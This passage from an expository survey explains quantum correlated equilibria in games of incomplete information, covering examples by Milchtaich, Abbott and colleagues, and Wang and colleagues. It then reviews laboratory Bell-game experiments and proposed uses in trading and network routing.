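Players of the same type then average 4 × 50/68, or about 2.94, and players of different types average 15 × 32/68, or about 7.06, so the overall average is 5. A mediator who knew both types could draw from this table and tell each player only their own action. Both would obey, because a player told "−1" expects 1.47 from obeying and 0.97 from switching, and a player told "+1" expects 8.53 from obeying and 0.53 from switching.

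Shared randomness can reproduce the pattern too. The average product of the two actions is 60/68 when the types differ and −32/68 when they are the same, so the largest of the CHSH totals is 120/68, or about 1.76. This is below the classical limit of 2, and all eight Bell inequalities hold. One suitable device draws from these plans:

| Row's plan (as A, as B) | Column's plan (as A, as B) | Probability |
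|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 9/68 |
| −1, +1 | +1, −1 | 23/68 |
| −1, −1 | +1, +1 | 2/68 |

It also draws each of these with all the signs reversed, with the same probability. But players would not follow it. If Row's plan is to play −1 as either type, Row can infer that Column will always play −1 or always play +1. In the first case, obeying earns nothing and switching to +1 earns 2 on average. In the second, obeying earns 2 and switching earns 7½.

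Milchtaich used a linear programme to show that every other type-unaware device also fails, and a short calculation confirms it. Suppose that when Row hears "always −1", Column plays +1 with probability a as type A and b as type B. A type-A Row expects 2a from obeying and 2(1 − a) + 7½b from switching, so obeying requires 4a − 2 ≥ 7½b. A type-B Row requires 4b − 2 ≥ 7½a. Adding these inequalities gives 4(a + b) − 4 ≥ 7½(a + b), which is impossible.

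The device can therefore never tell a player to play −1 as both types. But each type has to play −1 half the time, so every plan must give one type −1 and the other +1. If both players have such plans, they match when their types differ exactly when they would choose opposite actions if their types were the same, so the two outcomes must be equally likely. In the target, players of different types match 64 times in 68, while players of the same type choose opposite actions 50 times in 68.

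### Reading one answer and losing the other

Now suppose the players share a pair of particles with opposite spins, measure along these directions, and play +1 for up and −1 for down:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row measures at** | −62° | 152° |
| **Column measures at** | 0° | 90° |

Players of the same type measure at angles 62° apart, and players of different types measure at angles 152° apart, which produces the target pattern. When the types are the same, the results differ with probability cos²(31°), which is 50/68. When the types are different, the results match with probability 64/68.

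After measuring at 0°, a type-A Column cannot find out what a measurement at 90° would have shown, because the two measurements are incompatible. Column therefore learns the action for type A but nothing about the action for type B.

Row's directions are the best replies to Column's. If Row measures at an angle θ from Column's direction for the same type, on the side away from Column's other direction, Row's average payoff is 23/8 + cos θ + (15/8) sin θ. This is highest when tan θ = 15/8, or θ ≈ 62°, where it equals 5. Row would earn 4¾ by ignoring the particle and always playing +1.

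This new equilibrium pays less than the one in which both players always play +1. There they average 7½, and neither wants to switch. No belief-invariant advice does better, because if some type plays −1 with probability p, that adds at most 4p to the payoff when the types are the same and lowers it by at least 7½p when they differ. The particles therefore add equilibria without raising the best payoff. Milchtaich also shows how a new pattern of play can yield new payoffs. He adds spectators who make no choices and are paid according to the players' types and actions, so every different pattern gives a different list of average payoffs.

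### Sealed instruments

Milchtaich's example needs a restriction on Column. Row may measure in any direction in the plane, but Column's instrument has only two settings. If Column could also measure in any direction, a type-A Column could raise its average payoff from 5 to 5.64 by measuring at about −40°. The arrangement therefore isn't a quantum correlated equilibrium in the usual sense, where players may measure as they like. It works if Column receives a sealed instrument with a switch marked A and B. The example leaves open whether another quantum state could sustain the same pattern against every possible measurement.

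In Milchtaich's theory, the list of permitted measurements is part of the device. He proves that if each player has only one permitted measurement, the particles can achieve exactly what a type-unaware classical device can. If each player has several and they are all compatible, the particles can achieve exactly what sealed envelopes can when each player chooses which one to open. Achieving more than that requires incompatible measurements.

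In his example of this last case, two players never both have type A. One has type A and the other type B with probability 0.6, and both have type B with probability 0.4. Each gets 1 if their actions match and −1 if they don't. In the target pattern, an A and a B match 93% of the time, but two Bs match only 25% of the time. A type-B player who follows the advice averages 0.085, and might prefer to use the advice meant for type A because it matches a B's action far more often. This can be deterred only by a low match rate when both players use the advice for type A, which never happens if both are honest.

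With envelopes, the Bell inequalities allow two type-A messages to disagree at most 88% of the time, and a type-B player who opened the wrong envelope would average at least 0.166. Entangled particles with opposite spins always disagree when both players measure along the same direction. A type-B player who used the wrong setting would then average only 0.066, so players use the right one. The measuring instruments must also be sealed, because a type-B player who could measure in any direction would average 0.29.

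*Improving social welfare in non-cooperative games with different types of quantum resources* (Abbott, Mhalla and Pocreau, 2024) compares players who hold a particle with players who can access it only through a sealed box or a local operator. A player with a box can only enter a false type or change the answer that comes back. A player with a particle can do both and can also measure it differently. Every equilibrium for players who hold particles is therefore also an equilibrium for players with boxes, but some equilibria with boxes are not equilibria when players hold particles.

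Their counterexample is the GHZ game with the winning signs reversed, where each player gets 1 if the group wins. Suppose the first player's box measures 45° away from the best directions. The group then wins 85.4% of the time, and nobody can improve on this by lying to a box or changing its answer. If the first player held the particle directly, turning the magnet by 45° would let the group win every time. Abbott and colleagues also had to show that no other state gives the same results without this temptation. They did so with self-testing, a technique for proving that certain results could have come from only one state and one set of measurements, apart from irrelevant differences.

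Boxes may also raise welfare when the players' interests conflict. Abbott and colleagues searched by computer through games in which winners earn more for one answer than the other, with the two payoffs averaging 1. The best equilibria they found with boxes had higher welfare than the best they found with particles, by up to 0.023 in a three-player game and by up to 0.0021 and 0.008 in two five-player games. They could not prove that players with particles never do as well.

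Restricting how players measure their particles can also create a misleading advantage. In *Quantum advantage beyond entanglement in Bayesian game theory*, Lowe (2023) studied a CHSH game that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The players share a separable state with quantum discord, a kind of correlation that is disturbed by measuring one particle. If they may measure only in directions within a quarter-circle, they average 0.302, compared with 0.25 for a similar state without discord. But players who ignore the particles and always give opposite answers average 0.5, and Lowe finds that the separable state gives at most 0.5 even without the restriction.

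### A bet on the other player's choice

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues showed that a separable state can help even if players may measure however they like. Their simplest example changes the CHSH game, in which players win if their answers match when both have type A and differ otherwise. Row no longer has a type. Row chooses a letter, A or B, which counts as Row's type, and an answer of +1 or −1. Column still has a random type and gives an answer, but also guesses Row's letter. The payoffs are:

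- Each player gets 1 if they win the CHSH game and 0 if they lose.
- If Column guesses the letter correctly, Column gains 4w and Row loses 8w.
- If Column guesses wrongly, Column loses 4w and Row gains 8w.

The side bet has weight w. A correct guess lowers social welfare by 2w, and a wrong guess raises it by 2w. Row can neutralise the bet by choosing the letter with a fair coin that Column knows nothing about.

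In the quantum version, an advisor tosses one coin for Row's letter and another for Row's answer, and tells Row both results. The advisor then sends Column a single particle with this spin:

| Row's letter | Row's answer | Direction of Column's spin |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −90° |
| A | −1 | 90° |
| B | +1 | 180° |
| B | −1 | 0° |

Column measures at −45° as type A and at 45° as type B, as in the usual CHSH game, and guesses the letter by tossing a coin. The players win 85.4% of the time and the side bet averages zero, so welfare is 0.854 for any w.

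Column can't use the particle to guess the letter. For letter A, the spin is equally likely to point left or right, and for letter B, it is equally likely to point up or down. No measurement can tell these two mixtures apart. Column's best use of the particle is therefore to win the CHSH game, and the agreed measurements do that as well as possible. Row has no reason to deviate either, because Row would win only 14.6% of the time by keeping the letter but changing the answer, and half the time by changing the letter, whichever answer Row gave.

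Each draw produces one message and one particle in a known state, and the advisor never creates entanglement. In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed a way to share secret keys that uses four equivalent photon states.

### Why classical advice stops at three quarters

A classical advisor could make the players win every time. If Row's letter is B, Column must give the opposite of Row's answer, whichever type Column is. If the letter is A, Column must match Row's answer as type A and give the opposite as type B. Column's plan has the same answer for both types when the letter is B and different answers when it is A, so Column, who would hear the whole plan, could work out the letter.

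This limits welfare. A plan fits letter B if it gives the same answer for both of Column's types, and letter A if it gives different answers. Let T be the probability that Column's plan fits Row's letter. The players may win for both types when the plan fits, but they win for exactly one when it doesn't, so they win with probability at most ½ + T/2.

Column can always guess the letter that the plan fits, and will be right with probability T. In equilibrium Column must do at least this well, so the side bet lowers welfare by at least 2w(2T − 1). Welfare is then at most

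¾ + (T − ½) × (½ − 4w).

If w is at least 1/8, this cannot exceed ¾ when T is at least ½. When T is below ½, the players win less than ¾ of the time, and the side bet can't raise welfare, because Column would do better guessing by coin toss than losing on average. Classical welfare is therefore at most ¾ when w is at least 1/8, compared with 0.854 for the particle. Wang and colleagues found the same threshold by linear programming.

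When the side bet is small enough, classical advice is better. At w = 1/32, Row can always choose letter B. Column then always guesses correctly, and the players always win the CHSH game. Welfare is 15/16, and Row has no reason to switch letters.

This advantage has a different source from the one in games where entanglement raises a Bell score. If a court could enforce the advice, classical players would win the CHSH game every time, with Column guessing by coin toss, and welfare would be 1. A mediator could achieve this without a court by asking Column's type and replying with only one answer, from which Column would learn nothing about the letter. The particle is an imperfect substitute for that mediator, but Column doesn't have to reveal their type to anyone. Wang and colleagues call the classical loss the "price of privacy", meaning the loss from knowing too much.

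The construction extends to any game with independent types that entangled players can always win but classical players can't. In the magic square game, Row chooses which row to fill in, and Column makes a side bet by guessing it. The matching quantum advice gives welfare of 1. If Row's choice in a classical equilibrium is independent of Column's plan, the plan is ordinary shared randomness, and the players can win at most 8/9 of the time. If Row's choice depends on the plan, Column can profit from the side bet, and when the stakes are high enough, Row would do better to choose a row uniformly at random. As the stakes grow, classical welfare therefore falls to 8/9 or arbitrarily close to it.

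In a version of the GHZ game, two players choose their own types and a third guesses both. The classical limit is 7/8. In all the games that Wang and colleagues computed, classical welfare falls to its limit at some finite weight, but they don't know whether this always happens. They also don't know which separable states can help. They think discord is necessary but doubt that it is enough. They designed all these games to show the effect, and ask whether a game that arises naturally would show it too.

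### Eleven kinds of advice

Wang and colleagues use these results to extend the list of equilibrium notions for Bayesian games to eleven. The notions differ in who learns the players' types and what players can find out. In the table, a "box" is a sealed device that takes a type and returns one action.

| | Source of advice | Who else learns a player's type | What the player can find out | Allows more than |
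|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared classical signals | Nobody | The advice for all their types | |
| 2 | Separable quantum state | Nobody | The result of any measurement they choose | 1 |
| 3 | Any quantum state | Nobody | The result of any measurement they choose | 2 |
| 4 | Boxes with local behaviour | Nobody, but the box receives a report | One action for the reported type | 1, 2 |
| 5 | Boxes with quantum behaviour | Nobody, but the box receives a report | One action for the reported type | 3, 4 |
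| 6 | Belief-invariant mediator | The mediator, from reports | One action that reveals no other player's type | 5 |
| 7 | Unrestricted mediator | The mediator, from reports | One action, which may reveal other types | 6 |
| 8 | As 4, with true types | The source of the advice | One action for the true type | 4 |
| 9 | As 5, with true types | The source of the advice | One action for the true type | 5, 8 |
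| 10 | As 6, with true types | The source of the advice | One action that reveals no other player's type | 6, 9 |
| 11 | As 7, with true types | The source of the advice | One action, which may reveal other types | 7, 10 |

Each entry in the last column means that every equilibrium outcome under the earlier notion remains possible, and that some game has an additional equilibrium outcome. The modified CHSH game separates 1 from 2. The ordinary CHSH game separates 2 from 3, 4 from 5 and 5 from 6. The example of Abbott and colleagues separates 3 from 5.

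One game by Milchtaich separates each of notions 4 to 7 from its counterpart with true types. In this variant of the two-coin game, type-A players prefer to open the envelope meant for type B. The advice is local, but no source that relies on the players' reports can sustain it.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether boxes with local behaviour (4) can achieve anything that separable states (2) cannot. The original two-coin game shows that they can, because boxes can sustain its pattern and separable states cannot. In that pattern, players of the same type always match. A separable state is a random mixture of unlinked pairs, and two unlinked particles always give matching results only if each result is certain. Every pair in the mixture must therefore have fixed results for coins A and B. Particles with different fixed results are perfectly distinguishable, so a single measurement can reveal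 both coins to a player, and players who see both coins sometimes gain by disobeying.

*Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* left open whether every communication equilibrium with local behaviour is also a classical correlated equilibrium. Wang and colleagues present their games as the first to show that some are not, but the two-coin game, which Milchtaich traces to his 2014 article, already shows this.

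A mediator who learns the players' types does not always help. *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information* gives a two-player game in which a classical correlated equilibrium has the highest social welfare of any equilibrium a mediator can arrange using the players' reports.

In two-player games where the sum of the payoffs depends only on the types, none of the first seven kinds of advice changes either player's average payoff. Each player can still secure the value of the game by reporting a random type and then ignoring the advice, just as players can ignore advice in zero-sum games without types.

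## Can quantum advice be delivered and used?

Quantum advice needs a source of particles, a way to carry them without damage, and instruments that can measure them after the players learn their types. Physicists have built all of this in laboratories. The proposals for using it elsewhere are still calculations and simulations.

### Bell tests without loopholes

Experimenters have seen particles violate Bell inequalities since 1972, but for decades a sceptic could still explain the results classically. If the measurements were too slow or too close together, a signal could have passed between them, and if the detectors missed many photons, the rounds that counted might not have been typical. Missed photons matter a great deal in the ring-colouring game that Cleve and colleagues described. Players with a shared plan lose that game only when the referee asks about the one place where neighbouring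 points have the same colour, so a player who could claim a lost photon there would win every round that counted.

*Quantum Telepathy* (Ding and Xu, 2026) cites three experiments from 2015 that closed both loopholes at once. Bas Hensen and colleagues entangled two electron spins 1.3 km apart and measured both before light could travel between them. Over 245 rounds their CHSH total was 2.42, above the classical limit of 2 and equivalent to winning about 80% of rounds. Teams led by Lynden Shalm and Marissa Giustina used photons less than 200 metres apart. They exceeded the classical limit of a related inequality by a tiny margin, but over so many rounds that luck was not a plausible explanation.

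### Playing the games in the laboratory

In *Experimental Quantum Advantage in the Odd-Cycle Game* (2024), Drmota, Main and colleagues played the ring-colouring game with two strontium ions about 2 metres apart. Each ion had its own trap and control system, and a referee sent the questions electronically. On a ring of three points, players win 83.3% of the time with the best shared plan and 93.3% with perfect entanglement. The win rate in the experiment was about 91%.

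The ions beat the classical limit on rings of up to 19 points. Longer rings are harder because a shared plan fails on only one of the 2n possible questions for a ring of n points, which is 2.6% of questions at 19 points and 2.2% at 23. The ion experiment lost a little over 2% of rounds at every ring length, mostly because the entanglement was imperfect.

In a separate run on a ring of five points, the players lost about 4.6% of rounds. Any shared classical plan loses at least 10% there, so at most 46% of the rounds can have followed such a plan, even if the players won all the others. Drmota and colleagues conclude that at least 54% of the rounds cannot be explained by classical plans. A perfect CHSH experiment could show this for at most 41% of rounds.

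The experiment counted every round, which closes the detection loophole. The rules forbade messages, but messages were physically possible because each round took about 600 microseconds and light crosses 2 metres in 7 nanoseconds.

*Minimal Scenarios Witnessing Genuine Multipartite Nonlocality Possibilistically* (2026) cites a recent experiment that won the magic square game 98.3% of the time, above the classical limit of 88.9% but short of the theoretical 100%. *Nonlocal Games as Cross-Platform Quantum Benchmarks* (2026) describes games on trapped-ion processors that also exceeded classical limits. Both players' particles sit in one machine, so the scores measure the machine's accuracy and are little evidence about delivering advice. These experiments, like Pappa and colleagues' photon experiment, tested the physics, not whether people would follow the advice.

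### When messages are too slow

Quantum advice can be useful only if three conditions hold. Each player must have fresh private information, since the players could have planned for anything they knew in advance. They must act before a message can arrive, or be unable or unwilling to send one. Finally, one player's best action must depend on what the other sees and does, since otherwise each can decide alone.

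Li, Kikura and colleagues (2026), in *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games*, estimate the relevant times for three proposed uses:

| Use | Time to decide | Time for a message | Time before the game changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | 1–10 microseconds | Over 100 microseconds | 1–10 seconds |
| Power grids | 1–10 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds to 1 second | Over a minute |
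| Balancing network traffic | 1–10 microseconds | 10 microseconds to 10 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds |

In most of these proposals one organisation controls both decision-makers. They share a payoff, so nobody has to check whether each would obey.

### Trading at two exchanges

*Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (Brandenburger and La Mura, 2011) gives the example of two traders, one in New York and one in Shanghai. If both want to sell the same asset, they should use different markets to avoid competing. If they want to sell different assets, they should use the same market, because each adds to the demand for what the other is selling.

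*Coordinating Decisions via Quantum Telepathy* (Ding and Jiang, 2024) considers a firm with one server at the New York Stock Exchange and another at NASDAQ. The exchanges' data centres are 56.3 km apart, a distance light takes 188 microseconds to cross. The servers trade two related stocks. Each server sends out an offer to buy and an offer to sell, and the one sent first is slightly more likely to succeed.

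The stocks usually rise and fall together, so the servers reduce risk by choosing opposite orders. If both see a sign that the stocks have started to move in opposite directions, they should choose the same order. If only one sees the sign, opposite orders are somewhat better. This is the CHSH game when each server sees the sign half the time and opposite orders are clearly better unless both see it.

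In their detailed example, each server sees the sign with probability 0.3, independently of the other. The right combination scores 1 when both or neither see it. When only one does, opposite orders score 0.7 and matching orders 0.3. The average scores are:

| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared randomness | 0.790 |
| Entangled photons, with 5% lost on each side | 0.792 |
| Entangled particles, with none lost | 0.812 |
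| A mediator who sees both signals at once | 0.874 |

Losing one photon in twenty removes about nine tenths of the quantum gain. A server whose photon is missing has no information about whether the other server received one, so the two cannot switch to their best classical plan together.

In this example the gain disappears once more than 5.9% of photons are lost, and even the best optical fibre loses that many in about 1½ km. In any game with two possible observations per player, the gain disappears once more than a third are lost, which limits the fibre from the source to each player to 10.4 km. Sending photons directly through fibre therefore cannot link these two exchanges. Ding and Jiang suggest using pipes that guide light through a vacuum, which would lose far fewer photons according to simulations.

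### Storing entanglement in advance

The other remedy is a quantum memory, a device that holds a particle's state until the player needs it. Each exchange entangles a memory with a photon, and the two photons meet at a station halfway. When the station detects the right pattern, it signals both exchanges that their memories are now entangled. If a photon is lost, the exchanges try again. Ding and Jiang estimate that an attempt takes 230 microseconds and succeeds 5.5% of the time, so one memory at each exchange yields about 240 pairs per second. A million decisions per second would need about 4,300 memories at each end. With fewer, the servers could use entanglement for some decisions and a classical plan for the rest.

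The memory must also be quick to read. Drmota and colleagues needed 550 microseconds to read their ions, almost three times as long as light takes to travel between the exchanges. Other techniques can read trapped atoms in about a microsecond.

Li and colleagues, who work for a quantum hardware company, propose a system of ytterbium atoms with fast readout. They project 7,900 entangled pairs per second over 50 km of fibre, with a combined error of about 6%. They require the quantum strategy to beat every classical one by a statistically significant margin before the game changes. Showing this in the CHSH game takes fewer than a hundred rounds, or about a hundredth of a second. In the trading example above, the same error rate would shrink the gain from 0.022 to 0.003, and showing an advantage would take roughly 40,000 rounds, or five seconds, by which time the market may have changed.

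The test is stricter than a trader needs, because a small average gain is still profitable even if nobody can prove it within a few seconds. But the trader needs to know the current probabilities and payoffs to choose the right measurements.

### What recorded prices show

Ding and Jiang called their example a toy model and asked for a test with real data. Zhu, Pankovich and colleagues at the quantum computing company IonQ provided one in *Testing Quantum Advantage in High-Frequency Trading with Market-Derived Nonlocal Games* (November 2026). They used price records for three computer-chip stocks on twenty volatile days.

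In their game, two traders look for a stock that is cheaper on one exchange than on another. Each watches a different pair of exchanges, with one exchange in common. If both go after the same stock, they compete for the same shares. If they trade different stocks, one trade may slightly improve the price for the other. Zhu and colleagues replayed the records under every combination of actions to find the payoffs. They calculated the best classical score and an upper limit on the quantum score, and found no measurable difference between the two.

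The traders affected each other too little for entanglement to help. A collision cost at most about $2.60 on average, and trading different stocks gained about one cent. Entanglement still gave no advantage at these values when Zhu and colleagues added artificial price quotes to make joint opportunities more common.

They found one after raising the collision penalty to $200, about 77 times the measured amount, and the bonus for trading different stocks to $50, about 5,000 times the measured amount. On one altered day, simulated entangled traders then earned 8% more than the best classical ones. This shows that the method can detect an advantage when there is one, which makes the negative result more convincing. That result covers only one trading strategy, though, and a replay of old prices cannot show how the market would have reacted to different trades.

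### Sharing out network traffic

Ding and Xu describe two transmitters that can each use either of two channels. Each transmitter has a low or a high load of data to send, with equal probability. A channel can carry one high load and one low load, but not two high ones. The transmitters should therefore share one channel and leave the other free unless both loads are high, which is again the CHSH game.

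*Entanglement improves coordination in distributed systems* (Ferreira da Silva and Wehner, 2026) studies a more complex case. Customers arrive in pairs, one at each of two routers, and each router sends its customer to one of two servers. Between customers the servers do background work, which goes better without interruption. Sending both customers to the same server lets the other server continue its background work but makes customers wait longer, especially when their jobs are long. Each router sees only the length of its own customer's job.

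With entanglement, the routers closed up to 21% of the gap in waiting time between the best classical routers and routers that know both jobs. In simulations where customers arrived separately, the largest cuts in waiting time ranged from about 5% under light load to 14% under heavy load, and reached 18% when traffic came in bursts.

These figures assume perfect entanglement that is always available. Ferreira da Silva and Wehner also compared entanglement only with routers that never communicate. Real routers can use slightly outdated reports of how busy the servers are, and even a little of this information can help a great deal. Entanglement may therefore add less to a working network than these figures suggest, but no one has yet made that comparison. *Faster-than-light coordination for networked systems with quantum non-local games* (Arun, Chidambaram and Aaronson, 2025) reports both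 positive and negative results for networks, and notes that small existing devices, often working at room temperature, could deliver many of the gains.

### Mediators, faster messages and shared randomness

A designer would normally try shared randomness first because it is cheap and players can store as much as they need for years. In the trading example, it earns 0.790, compared with at most 0.812 for perfect entanglement.

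Faster communication would often do better than entanglement. In the power grid, messages take 100 milliseconds or more, largely because of processing and security checks. Light covers 300 km in one millisecond, so a faster dedicated link could let many controllers share their observations directly. Inside a data centre, light needs only about a third of a microsecond to cross 100 metres. Between distant stock exchanges, however, light is too slow, so no engineering could make communication fast enough.

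A trusted mediator who learns both players' types does better in the CHSH game than entanglement, but cannot help if the players must act before a message could travel between them. Even a mediator halfway between them needs that long to collect their reports and reply.

Entanglement is a more direct alternative to a mediator when players want privacy. The source sends out the entangled particles before the players learn their types, and each player then measures alone, so nobody else learns that player's type. Ding and Xu suggest this for competing telecom companies that don't want to reveal how much data they carry.

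Players who cannot afford their own equipment would lose some of this privacy. Abbott and colleagues expect many players to access quantum devices only through local "quantum centres" that share entangled states. Each centre would learn its client's type, but no centre would know every player's type.

Privacy and isolation can also make entanglement hard to deliver. Ding and Xu mention underwater drones, separated by cave walls, that could use entanglement to choose a meeting point. The walls that block messages would also block new entangled particles, so the drones would have to carry theirs with them. Ding and Xu don't expect quantum memories to store entanglement for long enough in the near future.

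### Sending one particle instead of two

Wang and colleagues showed that separable states can help players with conflicting interests. These states would make delivery easier, because only Column needs a particle in the researchers' modified CHSH game.

Losing a particle also does less damage, because Column can still guess and win half the time. The players stay above the classical limit of ¾ as long as at least about 71% of the particles arrive, which is possible over nearly 9 km of the best fibre. Column must measure the particle after learning their type, so they still have to store it or receive it at the right moment. The players must also trust the advisor, who knows Row's letter and answer and could reveal them to Column.

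Wang and colleagues leave open whether any game that arises naturally would show the advantage they describe. The same question applies to most proposed uses of entanglement, because their designers chose payoffs that lead to the CHSH game or something close to it. Ding and Xu suggest looking next at real problems in which each player pursues their own payoff.
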